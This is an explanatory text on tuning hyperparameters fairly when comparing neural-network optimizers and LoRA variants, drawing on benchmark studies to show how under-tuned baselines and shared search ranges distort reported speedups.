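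The argument applies only to the score that the search optimizes. It also fails if the experimenter fixes epsilon at 10⁻⁸, because Adam's search space then no longer includes the momentum optimizer, and either optimizer can score better.

Comparisons of learning rules have no such check. No learning rate or epsilon turns a fixed random feedback matrix into the transposed forward weights, so feedback alignment doesn't include backpropagation as a special case. When feedback alignment does worse, the cause could be the rule or the search, and only a better search can show which.

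### The dispute over adaptive optimizers

*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson et al., 2017) compared SGD and momentum with the adaptive optimizers Adam, RMSProp and AdaGrad. AdaGrad, the oldest of the three, sums all past squared gradients with equal weight. The models trained were an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a character-level language model on *War and Peace*, and two sentence parsers.

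In "The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning", Wilson et al. tuned carefully by the standards of the time. They tried five learning rates for each optimizer, added more if the best was at either end of the range, and tuned how the learning rate decayed during training. They left everything else at its default, including epsilon and the moment coefficients, because they had found that the learning rate and its decay affected performance most. The defaults differed between the three software libraries they used.

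On CIFAR-10, SGD had a test error of 7.65%, while RMSProp, the best adaptive method, had 9.60%. The standard deviations over five seeds were below 0.2 points, so seed noise can't explain the gap. SGD also had the lowest test loss on *War and Peace*, though RMSProp's was close. Wilson and colleagues concluded that adaptive methods "are not advantageous for machine learning".

They supported this with a constructed classification problem on which AdaGrad labels every new example as positive while SGD makes no errors. One feature gives the true label, a few common features are misleading, and many rare features each occur in a single training example. AdaGrad gives all of them weights of the same size, so the true feature has no more influence on the prediction than a misleading one. But the proof sets epsilon, the constant in AdaGrad's denominator, to zero, so it covers only the end of the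 epsilon range where AdaGrad is least like SGD.

Another weakness of the CIFAR-10 experiment was that Wilson and colleagues picked the configuration with the lowest training loss, because the data came without a validation set. This criterion did not take into account how well a configuration does on new images.

Choi and colleagues closed the CIFAR-10 gap between optimizers by tuning momentum and epsilon on VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network. When they also tuned the learning-rate schedule, every optimizer improved and there was still no gap.

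They then took two problems from *DeepOBS* (2019), a suite of standard tests for optimizers: a convolutional network on CIFAR-100 and another language model trained on *War and Peace*. When they tuned only the learning rate, they got the same rankings as *DeepOBS*, which contradicted the inclusion relationships. As they added hyperparameters to the search, the rankings changed until no optimizer did worse than one it includes.

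The best epsilon values spanned ten orders of magnitude across the experiments, so a default would have failed. For NAdam, which is Adam with Nesterov momentum, the best epsilon on ImageNet was 9,475, almost a trillion times the default.

With an epsilon of 9,475, the denominator in NAdam's update is practically constant, so NAdam is effectively Nesterov momentum. A tie between the two is therefore not evidence that dividing by the gradient's size helps on ImageNet. It does show that someone who has enough compute to tune epsilon loses no performance by choosing the more general optimizer.

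Choi and colleagues noted that they had not varied the batch size, which other researchers had found to widen the gaps between optimizers. They also expected their detailed findings to hold only for similar workloads and similar tuning, meaning tens to hundreds of quasi-random trials in a box-shaped search space.

Teja S and colleagues objected that a hierarchy of optimizers does not show how easy it is to find the settings that make the more general optimizer better. They described the 2019 comparison by Choi and colleagues as a benchmark for an infinite budget, and pointed out that its search spaces had been chosen by hand for each dataset. If an optimizer's best configurations occupy a tiny part of its search space, it may be the best in principle and still a poor choice for someone who can run only ten trials.

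In their experiments, Teja S and colleagues gave each optimizer one search distribution for all nine tasks. The most reliable choice was Adam with only the learning rate tuned and everything else at its default, even at their larger budgets. Tuning more settings became more useful as the budget grew. Adding a hyperparameter can therefore make the result of a small search worse. This is consistent with the inclusion argument, which applies to a search that continues until it finds the best settings.

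### Narrow and broad ranges for the same optimizer

The width of the ranges has the same effect. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* by comparing AdamW with itself. They drew values on a logarithmic scale from two search spaces, one inside the other.

| Setting | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0002 to 0.005 | 0.000005 to 0.02 |
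| Weight decay | 0.02 to 0.5 | 0.000005 to 2 |
| 1 − β₁ | fixed at 0.1 | 0.001 to 1 |
| β₂ | fixed at 0.999 | fixed at 0.999 |

Weight decay controls how strongly AdamW shrinks the weights at each step. Dahl and colleagues ran 100 configurations from each search space on eight workloads. They then simulated a 20-trial search 1,000 times by drawing groups of 20 from those results and keeping the best of each group.

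The broad space contains everything in the narrow one, so with unlimited trials it would do at least as well. With 20 trials, however, the narrow space had the better median on all eight workloads, though its advantage on one of them, advertisement click prediction, was too small to matter much. For a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, the median error was 23.3% with the narrow space and 24.3% with the broad one. On a speech recognition workload, it was 11.3% with the narrow space and 12.1% with the broad one. Because only the ranges differed, a researcher who gave AdamW the broad space and a new optimizer a well-chosen narrow one could report an improvement of one percentage point on ImageNet from the choice of ranges alone.

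The broad search rarely draws good values of all three hyperparameters at once, which explains the result. On a logarithmic scale, the narrow learning-rate range covers 39% of the broad one, and the narrow weight-decay range covers 25%, so about 10% of the broad draws, or two trials out of 20, land inside both. Those trials also need a good β₁. If the good values of 1 − β₁ span one factor of ten and the search range spans three, an average of fewer than one trial in 20 will have good values of all three.

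The narrow space could also have done worse. Dahl and colleagues noted that both spaces looked reasonable beforehand, and that one might have worried that the narrow one excluded small enough values of weight decay. If a workload had needed a weight decay of 0.001, no number of trials in the narrow space would have found it. At any finite budget, either space may give the better result.

Fixing a hyperparameter is the same as giving it a range of zero width, and it can also decide how algorithms rank. Dahl and colleagues scored several optimizers from 0 to 1 based on how many workloads they trained to a target accuracy and how quickly. Each search had 20 trials. They ran each optimizer with β₁ fixed at 0.9, with β₁ tuned, and with a preset list of 20 configurations instead of ranges.

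| Optimizer | β₁ fixed at 0.9 | β₁ tuned | List of 20 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.600 | 0.850 | 0.836 |
| AdamW | 0.597 | 0.600 | 0.725 |
| SGD with Nesterov momentum | 0 | 0 | 0.233 |
| SGD with ordinary momentum | 0 | 0 | 0.231 |

NAdamW and AdamW tie when β₁ is fixed at 0.9, but NAdamW wins by 0.25 when β₁ is tuned. The search ranges explain why. Based on an earlier, larger search, Dahl and colleagues had let β₁ vary from 0.5 to 0.98 for AdamW and from 0.9 to 0.996 for NAdamW. The default of 0.9 is well inside AdamW's range but at the lower limit of NAdamW's.

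The zeros for SGD come from the ranges too. In the larger search, the two momentum methods between them had given the best result on three of the eight workloads. But their good configurations were so scattered that ranges wide enough to include them also included so many bad ones that 20 random draws seldom found a good one. A list of configurations that had each worked on at least one workload did better. The lists and the ranges both came from the workloads used for scoring, so all these scores are probably slightly better than the optimizers would get on a new task.

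### Moment coefficients and epsilon in language models

Most of the argument about epsilon concerned image classifiers. For language models, the most detailed figures come from Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, first released in 2025. They found a good AdamW configuration for each of six combinations of model size (130 to 520 million parameters) and training length, then changed one setting at a time and recorded the final loss. All six configurations had β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.98.

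| Change from the best configuration found | Effect on the loss in the six cases |
|---|---|
| β₁ to 0.95 | up by 0.002 to 0.011 |
| β₁ to 0.98 | up by 0.094 to 0.353 in four cases, failed in two |
| β₂ to 0.95 | up by 0.001 to 0.007 |
| β₂ to 0.9 | up by 0.006 to 0.016 |
| Epsilon to other values from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ | between down by 0.001 and up by 0.006 |
| Learning rate doubled | up by 0.009 to 0.015 in three cases, failed in three |

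A failed run here ended with a loss above 7, while the good runs ended between 3.1 and 3.6. On the largest of these models, AdamW's loss was 0.031 higher than that of Soap, a newer optimizer. A slightly wrong β₂ would change that gap a little, but a β₁ of 0.98 would raise AdamW's loss on the same model by 0.119, almost four times the gap.

So β₁ can matter a great deal, but mostly when it is too high. β₂ matters slightly over the values in the table, and epsilon hardly at all between 10⁻²⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰. The epsilon result doesn't settle the older dispute, because Wen and colleagues tried no large values. Large values may well be useless for language models, since they turn Adam into SGD with momentum. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) note in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* that SGD often matches AdamW in computer vision but falls well behind on language models.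 That is a reason to keep epsilon small for language models, although the comparison doesn't test large epsilon values directly.

A sweep that changes one setting at a time can show that a small change doesn't help, but it can miss a better region that requires changing two settings together. For example, raising ε to 1 while the learning rate stays at 0.008 would ruin the run, even if ε = 1 worked well with a learning rate of 1.

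Wen and colleagues also identified which settings need retuning as the model or the training run grows. For AdamW, these were the learning rate, warmup period, weight decay and batch size, while one value each of β₁, β₂ and epsilon stayed good enough throughout. Lion, which steps by the sign of a running average of the gradient, needed β₂ retuned, and Mars, a variant of Adam that reduces noise in the gradient, needed β₁ retuned. Retuning only AdamW's list for every optimizer will therefore leave some of the other optimizers poorly tuned.

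### Why identical ranges are not neutral

Giving every method the same ranges can still favour one of them, even if nobody intended it, because a range may suit one method better than another. The same study has an example in Cautious, a variant of AdamW that skips the step for any weight whose running average of gradients has the opposite sign to its current gradient. These are the final losses for the 300-million-parameter model under two configurations with the same learning rate, batch size, warmup and weight decay.

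| β₁ | AdamW | Cautious | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.264 | 3.286 | AdamW by 0.022 |
| 0.95 | 3.271 | 3.271 | Tie |
| 0.98 | 7.351 (failed) | 3.260 | Cautious |
| Own best | 3.264 | 3.260 | Cautious by 0.004 |

AdamW wins when both optimizers use a value of 0.9, but seems not to work when both use 0.98. When each uses its own best value, they differ by only 0.004, barely more than the 0.003 improvement that Wen and colleagues required before accepting a new setting.

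Learning rates cause the same problem. On the 130-million-parameter model with the shortest training run, AdamW did best at 0.008 and was already worse at 0.004. Lion did best at 0.001 and failed at 0.008. A shared range of 0.004 to 0.032 would have made Lion look useless, and a shared range of 0.0005 to 0.002 would have kept AdamW well below its best rate.

Making a shared range wide enough for every algorithm brings back the drawbacks of a broad search space. Dahl and colleagues ended up with learning rates of 0.0001 to 0.01 for AdamW and 0.1 to 10 for SGD with momentum, which don't overlap. Their weight-decay ranges were 0.005 to 1 and 0.0000001 to 0.00001, respectively. A single search space covering both optimizers' ranges would put about 13% of its trials in AdamW's region and 11% in momentum's. Both optimizers would waste most of their trials, and the one less sensitive to poor settings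 would probably win.

Identical ranges are even harder to defend when comparing learning rules. Target propagation has a noise level and a second learning rate that backpropagation lacks. The same value of a shared setting, such as epsilon, can also have different effects under the two rules when their error signals differ in size.

### Setting the ranges

The experimenter can instead choose every method's ranges by the same procedure, even if the resulting ranges differ. A reasonable start is to run the same number of pilot trials for each method, over broad ranges around its recommended values. Dahl and colleagues built their ranges this way, taking the best of 200 trials on each workload and setting the learning-rate and weight-decay ranges to cover those winners, with a small margin on each side. For the two SGD variants, the resulting ranges were too wide to search well, so they dropped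 outlying winners whenever a trial closer to the rest had scored similarly. Pilot trials are a form of tuning, so they should count toward the tuning budget.

Weight decay, epsilon and 1 − β, where β is either of Adam's moment coefficients, need a logarithmic scale, as learning rates do. Adam's inventors loosely advised that both coefficients should be close to 1. Teja S and colleagues suggest searching 1 − β on a logarithmic scale, which turns this advice into a distribution that a computer can sample from.

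The best values of epsilon and the learning rate α rise together, so Choi and colleagues searched over epsilon and the ratio α/ε instead of epsilon and α. Suppose that epsilon ranges from 1 to 10,000 and that good runs need a ratio between about 0.3 and 3. Good learning rates then run from 0.3, when epsilon is 1, to 30,000, when it is 10,000. A separate learning-rate range with a small margin would go from 0.1 to 100,000. That range spans six factors of ten, of which only one is right for any given epsilon, so one trial in six would have a suitable pair. If we draw the ratio from 0.1 to 10 instead, half of the trials do.

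Searching over the ratio of the learning rate to epsilon helps only where epsilon is large compared with the gradients. At an epsilon of 10⁻⁸ the ratio isn't useful, because the learning rate alone sets the step size. If both regions are worth exploring, two separate searches are simpler, one with a small fixed epsilon and an ordinary learning-rate range, and the other with a large epsilon and a range for the ratio. With only a few trials, the results of Teja S and colleagues favour leaving epsilon at its default and using the trials to tune the learning rate. The write-up should then describe the method as Adam with its default epsilon, since no other values of epsilon were tested.

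### Checking the edges

If the best value found is at the end of the range searched, that suggests a better one lies beyond it. In such cases, Wilson and colleagues extended the range until the best value had worse ones on both sides. For example, if they had tried learning rates of 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 and found 2 best, they would try 4, then 8 if 4 was better, and so on. They applied this rule to every optimizer. Extending the range for only one method would give it a better search than its rivals.

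With random search, a single best trial may fall near the edge of a range by luck. Even if a setting has no effect, the best trial has a 20% chance of falling in the top or bottom tenth of its range. It is safer to look at the best five or so trials. All five would fall in the top fifth of a range by chance only about once in 3,000 searches, so a cluster like that is a good reason to extend the range. A range doesn't need extending if runs beyond its edge fail. For example, a best learning rate of 0.008 is well bracketed if 0.004 gives a worse loss and 0.016 doesn't train.

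In the AdamW tables from Wen and colleagues, several of the best hyperparameter values are at the edge of the listed range, so better values may lie outside it. The tables list 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98 for both β₁ and β₂, and in all six cases the best β₁ was 0.9 and the best β₂ was 0.98. On the largest model, the best learning rate, 0.004, was also the lowest listed. AdamW was the baseline in that study, so any improvement from values outside these ranges would shrink the newer optimizers' lead.

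Semenov and colleagues tested a β₂ above the range that Wen and colleagues searched. They retuned AdamW for longer runs of a 124-million-parameter model, found that β₂ = 0.999 beat the customary 0.95, and recommend raising it further as training gets longer. Wen and colleagues would probably have gained little from a higher β₂, because raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 lowered their loss by 0.005 to 0.011, and raising it to 0.98 lowered the loss by only another 0.001 to 0.007. Their batches were also at least four times as large as those in most of the 124-million-parameter runs. The roughly 50 steps that AdamW averages over at β₂ = 0.98 therefore covered at least as much text as 200 steps in those runs, so the best β₂ for Wen and colleagues may be lower.

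## Tuning the baseline as carefully as the new method

People who invent an optimizer try many configurations of it before they publish, but they often copy the baseline's configuration from an earlier paper. If the copied configuration is poor, every new optimizer compared with that baseline looks better than it is.

AdamW has been an under-tuned baseline in research on language-model pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Wen and colleagues re-examined the recipe published with GPT-3 in 2020, which has a peak learning rate of 0.0006. At least seven later studies had adopted it, including the papers that introduced the optimizers Mars and Cautious. Tuning only the learning rate for a model with 100 million parameters made AdamW up to twice as fast. In their experiments, the best rate for a model of about that size was 0.008, 13 times the GPT-3 rate.

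The optimizers Mars, Cautious and Sophia were each claimed in their papers to be about twice as fast as AdamW. Just tuning AdamW better could produce a speedup that large.

Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to AdamW's final loss at several training lengths and used it to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match the new optimizer's loss. They defined the speedup as that amount divided by the amount the new optimizer used.

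```
AdamW's loss after D tokens     L(D) = α D^(−B) + β
speedup                         D_AdamW / D_new, where L(D_AdamW) = the new optimizer's loss
```

If a new optimizer reaches a loss of 3.20 after 5 billion tokens (word fragments) and AdamW would need 7 billion, the speedup is 1.4. Because these curves are nearly flat, a small error in the baseline's loss becomes a large error in the speedup. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, give the conversion:

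```
relative change in compute = relative change in loss / scaling exponent
                       40% = 2% / 0.05
```

An AdamW baseline whose loss is 2% too high would therefore make any rival appear about 1.4 times as fast. Wen and colleagues found no optimizer that was more than 1.4 times as fast as their tuned AdamW. The published claim closest to their measurement was Soap's, a speedup of 1.4, and Soap's inventors had run a separate hyperparameter search for the baseline.

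Even a tuned baseline can mislead if the training code is flawed. The Sophia paper tuned AdamW's peak learning rate. But its code did not fully shuffle the training data, and AdamW's best learning rate is much lower than usual with poorly shuffled data. When Wen and colleagues compared the two optimizers on properly shuffled data, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 500 million parameters.

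### Why a shared setting can suit only one method

Like identical search ranges, a shared configuration can favour one method, because a change to an algorithm usually moves its best settings.

Lion did best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1. Their learning rates help explain the difference. At each step, both optimizers shrink every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, and Lion's best learning rate on the smallest model was an eighth of AdamW's.

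```
Lion     0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006
AdamW    0.008 × 0.1 = 0.0008
```

The best amount of shrinkage is nearly the same for AdamW and Lion. A researcher who sets weight decay to the usual 0.1 for both gives AdamW the right amount but Lion only a sixth of it.

Learning rates change for a different reason. In a simple example, the loss depends on a single weight w, whose best value is zero. The curvature c measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes.

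```
loss = ½ c w²       gradient = c w       new w = (1 − learning rate × c) × w
```

With curvature c, the weight reaches zero in one step if the learning rate is 1/c, and it moves further away at every step if the rate is above 2/c. Suppose the old method has a curvature of 1 and the new one a curvature of 10.

| Learning rate | Old method: error left after one step | New method: error left after one step |
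|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 400%, growing |
| 1 | 0% | 900%, growing |

At a learning rate of 0.05, the new method looks far better than the baseline, but at 0.5 it appears not to work. When each method uses its own best learning rate, both solve the problem in one step.

### Ten fine-tuning methods with nearly the same peak

Something very close to this toy example has happened with LoRA, an efficient way to fine-tune a language model (train it further for a particular task). LoRA freezes each large weight matrix W, adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and trains only B and A. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8 (the width of the thin matrices), LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

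Researchers have published dozens of variants of LoRA. The DoRA paper, for instance, reported a 37.2% gain on commonsense questions, and the paper on a later variant, LoFT, reported a further 40% gain over DoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko et al., 2026) checked how 64 such papers had tuned their experiments. Forty-six presented results at a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

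One study compared nine variants of LoRA with plain LoRA, trying learning rates across three orders of magnitude and running each configuration three times. On Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model trained here on mathematics, the ten methods had peak accuracies within 0.84 percentage points of one another. The methods' best learning rates differed by a factor of up to 18.

The next table compares the accuracy, in percent, of a one-billion-parameter model on mathematics when trained with plain LoRA and with PiSSA, at rank 128 and batch size 64. PiSSA is a variant of LoRA that starts B and A from the strongest components of W instead of from zeros and random numbers.

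| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.12 | 13.67 | PiSSA by 4.55 |
| 0.0002 | 17.54 | 20.68 | PiSSA by 3.14 |
| 0.00063 | 20.46 | 19.11 | LoRA by 1.35 |
| 0.0011 | 19.83 | 15.53 | LoRA by 4.30 |
| Own best | 20.46 | 20.68 | PiSSA by 0.22 |

A researcher who compared the methods at a learning rate of 0.00002 could truthfully report that PiSSA improves accuracy by 50% in relative terms. When each method uses its own best learning rate, their accuracies differ by 0.22 points, well within the standard deviation of almost 0.8 points for each method across the three runs.

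Lee and colleagues measured the curvature at the start of training to find out why the best learning rates differ. PiSSA's curvature was about ten times plain LoRA's, and its best learning rate on Qwen3-0.6B was ten times lower, as the toy example predicts. The prediction held less well for two other variants, which had up to 100 times the curvature but a best rate only 18 times lower. DoRA starts from the same point as LoRA, so the initial curvature can't explain any difference between those two.

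The best learning rate also depends on the batch size. For plain LoRA, it rose from 0.0002 with a batch size of 16 to 0.0011 with a batch size of 128, so a rate copied from a paper that used a different batch size may be several times too high or too low.

The remaining differences between the methods are small and depend on the conditions. PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.67 points at low ranks and led by 0.33 at rank 256. On models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, where Lee and colleagues tested only four of the variants, the best and worst methods were 0.43 to 1.81 points apart. A paper that tunes the learning rate carefully but tests only one rank could therefore still find a winner, and that result might not hold at another rank.

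### Splitting a gap into two parts

Comparing two methods at a shared setting, and then each at its own best setting, shows how much of the gap between them comes from tuning. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) does this for a small change to Muon. Muon normally keeps its weight-decay coefficient, λ, constant. The variant, Muon-SW, weakens the decay as the learning rate η falls during training.

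```
constant decay    new w = w × (1 − ηₜ λ)
scaled decay      new w = w × (1 − ηₜ λ × ηₜ/η_max)
```

With the same λ, scaled decay shrinks the weights less. Under the schedule in the main runs, it applies 73% as much decay in total. If the shared λ is too strong for both methods, scaled decay will therefore lose less performance, whether or not the timing of the decay helps.

The shared setting in this experiment was too strong. It came from a formula Microsoft had fitted for its own language model, and a careful researcher might reasonably have used it without further tuning. For Xin's smallest model, the best product of learning rate and weight decay was 0.19 times the formula's value with constant decay, and 0.26 times with scaled decay.

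The loss here is in bits per byte of unseen text, and lower is better. As before, each method's shortfall is the difference between its best loss and its reported loss, which here is the loss at the shared setting.

```
untuned gap = tuned gap + (baseline's shortfall − new method's shortfall)
     0.0350 = 0.0026    + 0.0324
```

Tuning accounts for 93% of the original gap. In terms of compute, the saving from Muon-SW drops from a factor of 1.52 to 1.03.

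The remaining difference of 0.0026 is probably real. All four paired seeds favoured Muon-SW, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0018 to 0.0034. The lower end is just under 0.002, which Xin had chosen in advance as the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

Xin repeated the comparison on two larger models. These are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the table gives the number of active parameters. The gaps are in thousandths of a bit per byte.

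| Active parameters | Untuned gap | Tuned gap | Part due to tuning | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 34.99 | 3.59 | 31.40 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 31.05 | 4.03 | 27.02 | 13% |
| 15.0 million | 24.07 | 5.14 | 18.93 | 21% |

The tuned gap for the smallest model is 3.59 here instead of 2.6 because these sweeps varied only the weight decay and kept the learning rate fixed.

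The surviving share doubles partly because Muon-SW's advantage grows and partly because the part due to tuning shrinks by 40%, since the formula happens to suit larger models better. If the tuned gap had stayed at 3.59, the share would still have risen to 16%. The tuned gap is the better figure to follow because it doesn't depend on how bad the shared setting was.

The tuned gap grew by 43%, from 3.59 to 5.14. That suggests the benefit increases with model size, but the evidence is weak. The two larger models had one seed per setting, and the increase is only about twice the gap's standard deviation across seeds. At the largest size, the estimated best settings for both methods also lay outside the range Xin sampled. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the trend may not hold for larger ones.

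### How to tune eleven optimizers

Testing two versions of Muon on tiny models took 81 runs on a single graphics card. Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, some with eight or more settings, on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, so they divided the tuning into three phases.

In the first phase, they started each optimizer with settings close to those its inventors recommended. They then changed one setting at a time, trying every value on a list, until no single change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. With AdamW, for example, lengthening the warmup (the period in which the learning rate climbs to its peak) from 1,000 to 2,000 steps cut the loss from 3.298 to 3.282. Halving the batch size then cut it to 3.263. Together, these changes to the baseline lowered the loss by 0.035, slightly more than Soap's lead over AdamW on the largest model in this phase.

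They did this for the six combinations of model size and training length mentioned earlier. Training length is usually given relative to the Chinchilla rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

The second phase covered six more combinations but retuned only the settings whose best values had changed with model size or training length. To identify these, Wen and colleagues listed the configurations whose loss was within 0.0064 of the best in each combination. If one value of a setting appeared on all six lists, they fixed the setting at that value. This left four settings to retune for AdamW but only the learning rate for Muon.

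For the third phase, they fitted a formula to the twelve results for each remaining setting and used it to choose values for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.

```
best value = α N^(−A) D^(−B) + β
```

The fastest optimizers, including Muon, Soap and Kron, were all matrix-based, meaning they multiply the gradient of each weight matrix by other matrices instead of scaling each weight separately. They were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models, about 1.3 times as fast at 300 to 500 million parameters, and about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size, NAdamW did about as well as Muon and Soap. Muon also no longer led on practical tests, averaging 66.98% across ten benchmarks, compared with 67.15% for AdamW.

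These speedups also depend on tuning the new optimizer well. In the longest training run at 520 million parameters, doubling Soap's learning rate removed its advantage over Mars.

### Why two large benchmarks disagree

Semenov and colleagues also tuned each optimizer separately but got a different ranking from Wen and colleagues. They trained about 2,900 models, using roughly 30,000 GPU hours. On their largest standard model, with 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and Mars were clearly ahead of all the others, including Soap and D-Muon, a version of Muon with weight decay on all its weights. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, so the conflict is over Mars, which they found to be behind the matrix-based optimizers.

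Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size. Their batches had at least 400,000 tokens, while Semenov and colleagues used batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens in their most thorough experiments. Small batches make the gradient noisy, and Mars and AdEMAMix both reduce noise, so these two methods should do relatively well there.

This explanation doesn't fit Mars. Semenov and colleagues found that Mars did poorly with their smallest batches and improved as the batches grew. Only AdEMAMix did better, both with batches of 0.26 million tokens and in the 720-million-parameter runs, which used batches of a million tokens.

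Wen and colleagues' second explanation, that the learning rates were too low, is more convincing. On their 520-million-parameter model, the best learning rates were mostly between 0.004 and 0.008. Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002 on their larger models, reusing values from smaller ones and not retuning some optimizers. Their own data suggest that this was too low for the matrix-based optimizers. When they tried five learning rates in long runs of a 124-million-parameter model, Soap and D-Muon did best at 0.002, the highest value tested. Mars did almost equally well at all five, so a low maximum would have affected it little. Wen and colleagues also improved Muon's results by giving it a separate learning rate for the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers.

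Semenov and colleagues stress a different source of disagreement, the default settings in popular training code. They tried to reproduce the comparison by Soap's inventors on a 583-million-parameter model, with similar batch sizes and the same training length relative to model size. In the inventors' code, the learning rate fell only to a tenth of its peak, the weight decay was very small, and the loss included an extra term that penalizes large outputs. When Semenov and colleagues let the learning rate fall to a hundredth of its peak, set the weight decay to 0.1 and removed the extra term, AdamW beat Soap.

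Even with a separate search for AdamW, an unsuitable default outside the search can hurt one optimizer more than the other.

In experiments by Semenov and colleagues, Lion with a weight decay of 0.5 beat AdamW with the usual 0.1 at every training length except the longest, but so did AdamW with a weight decay of 0.5. Someone who tuned weight decay only for Lion would have credited Lion with an improvement that AdamW could at least partly match.

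### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A full hyperparameter search on the largest models takes too much compute, so researchers tune small models and use the same values on the large ones. This works better for some optimizers than for others. When Semenov and colleagues increased model size from 124 million to 210 million parameters, AdamW's best settings stayed the same, but they had to halve Lion's learning rate.

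Wen and colleagues tested their formula by repeating the full first-phase search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. For a loss of about 3, that is 0.1%, or roughly 2% in compute by the conversion above, so AdamW was well tuned. They don't describe this check for Muon or Soap. If the formula worked less well for those, part of the fall in speedup from 1.4 to 1.1 would be due to poor tuning of the new optimizers.

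Qiu and colleagues make a similar argument, and in their experiments the advantage does not shrink. They set the learning rate using maximal update parameterization (μP), a theory that requires each step to change a layer's outputs by about the same amount however wide the layer is.

Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, and each of a layer's outputs sums contributions from all its inputs. In a layer with three times as many inputs, the same learning rate changes the output about three times as much, so μP divides the rate by three. Muon limits how much its update to a whole matrix can change the output, so for a square matrix its learning rate should stay the same.

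```
Adam    learning rate ∝ 1 / inputs
Muon    learning rate ∝ √(outputs / inputs)
```

Wen and colleagues' largest model is three times as wide as their smallest (1,536 versus 512). Applying Adam's rule to Muon over that range would leave Muon with a third of the learning rate that the theory prescribes. Qiu and colleagues note that researchers used this rule in at least one large study of Muon.

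With the right learning-rate scaling rule for each optimizer, and weight decay inversely proportional to width, they found that Muon, Soap and Soap's forerunner Shampoo were all about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they left the learning rates unscaled, the speedups quickly disappeared as the models grew. A shrinking advantage can therefore come entirely from settings that suit the large models poorly.

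They suggest that poor scaling is the main reason studies of these optimizers disagree, but this remains a hypothesis. Wen and colleagues scaled their learning rates with a separate fitted formula for each optimizer, and the one for Muon may have been accurate too. The difference in training length doesn't resolve the conflict either. The speedup of 1.1 comes from runs with eight times the Chinchilla amount of data, and at smaller sizes Wen and colleagues found that more data increased the speedup. A full search for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, like the one for AdamW, would help settle the matter.

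Even with μP, the best learning rate for some matrix-based optimizers changed with model width, so Qiu and colleagues had to add further corrections, such as splitting large matrices into blocks.

Xin measured how errors in transferring hyperparameters between model sizes affect a comparison. A formula fitted to the two smaller models overestimated the best product of learning rate and weight decay for the third by a factor of 1.3 for constant decay and 1.5 for scaled decay. These errors raised the loss by 0.0014 and 0.0020. Xin calls the increases comparable to the gap between the tuned methods, though at this size they are 27% and 39% of it. Their effect on the result depends on which method uses the transferred setting.

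| Setting for constant decay | Setting for scaled decay | Gap in favour of scaled decay |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned at this size | Tuned at this size | 0.0051 |
| Transferred | Transferred | 0.0045 |
| Transferred | Tuned at this size | 0.0065 |
| Tuned at this size | Transferred | 0.0031 |

When both methods use settings transferred from a smaller model, the errors mostly cancel. If only one method does, the gap between them can differ by a factor of two depending on which method it is. The third row covers papers that tune the new method at full size but take the baseline's settings from a smaller model.

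Using the smallest model's best multipliers without correction would have been worse. If the loss rises quadratically away from the optimum, as Xin assumed when fitting the curves, it would be roughly 0.005 higher with constant decay and 0.009 higher with scaled decay. Each increase is at least about as large as the tuned gap.

A researcher who can't search at full size can still train both methods there at the predicted learning rate, half that rate and twice that rate, which takes six runs. If the predicted rate is best for both, the transfer has probably worked for that setting. If either method does better at half or twice the rate, the comparison isn't ready to publish.

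### Advantages that survive

Some methods keep a clear lead over a tuned baseline. The matrix-based optimizers were still about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models below 520 million parameters, after the most thorough tuning described for them. Lee and colleagues note that LoRA-One, a variant they did not test, beat plain LoRA by about 2% in its inventors' experiments, which included full learning-rate sweeps.

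If the new method has a large lead, a modest sweep of the baseline's hyperparameters can be enough to rule out poor tuning as the cause. In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) trained language models on puzzles by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Their method keeps generating new puzzles at the edge of what the model can solve. On questions about dice probabilities it reached 71.8% accuracy, against 33.3% for the best of six other ways of choosing puzzles. All the methods had used the same learning rate, 0.000001, which may have suited only the new one.

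To check, Faro and colleagues retrained two of the baselines, including the strongest, at six learning rates from half to 50 times the original. The original rate was the best or tied for best, and no run ended above about 35%. They did not run a similar sweep for their own method, so the extra tuning could only have helped the baselines. The sweep used one seed, which would be too few for a close result but is enough for a gap of more than 35 points.

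The check covers only the learning rate on the dice task. On decimal arithmetic, the new method led the baseline 34.7% to 31.0%, with standard deviations of about 3 points, so a better-tuned baseline might well catch up there.

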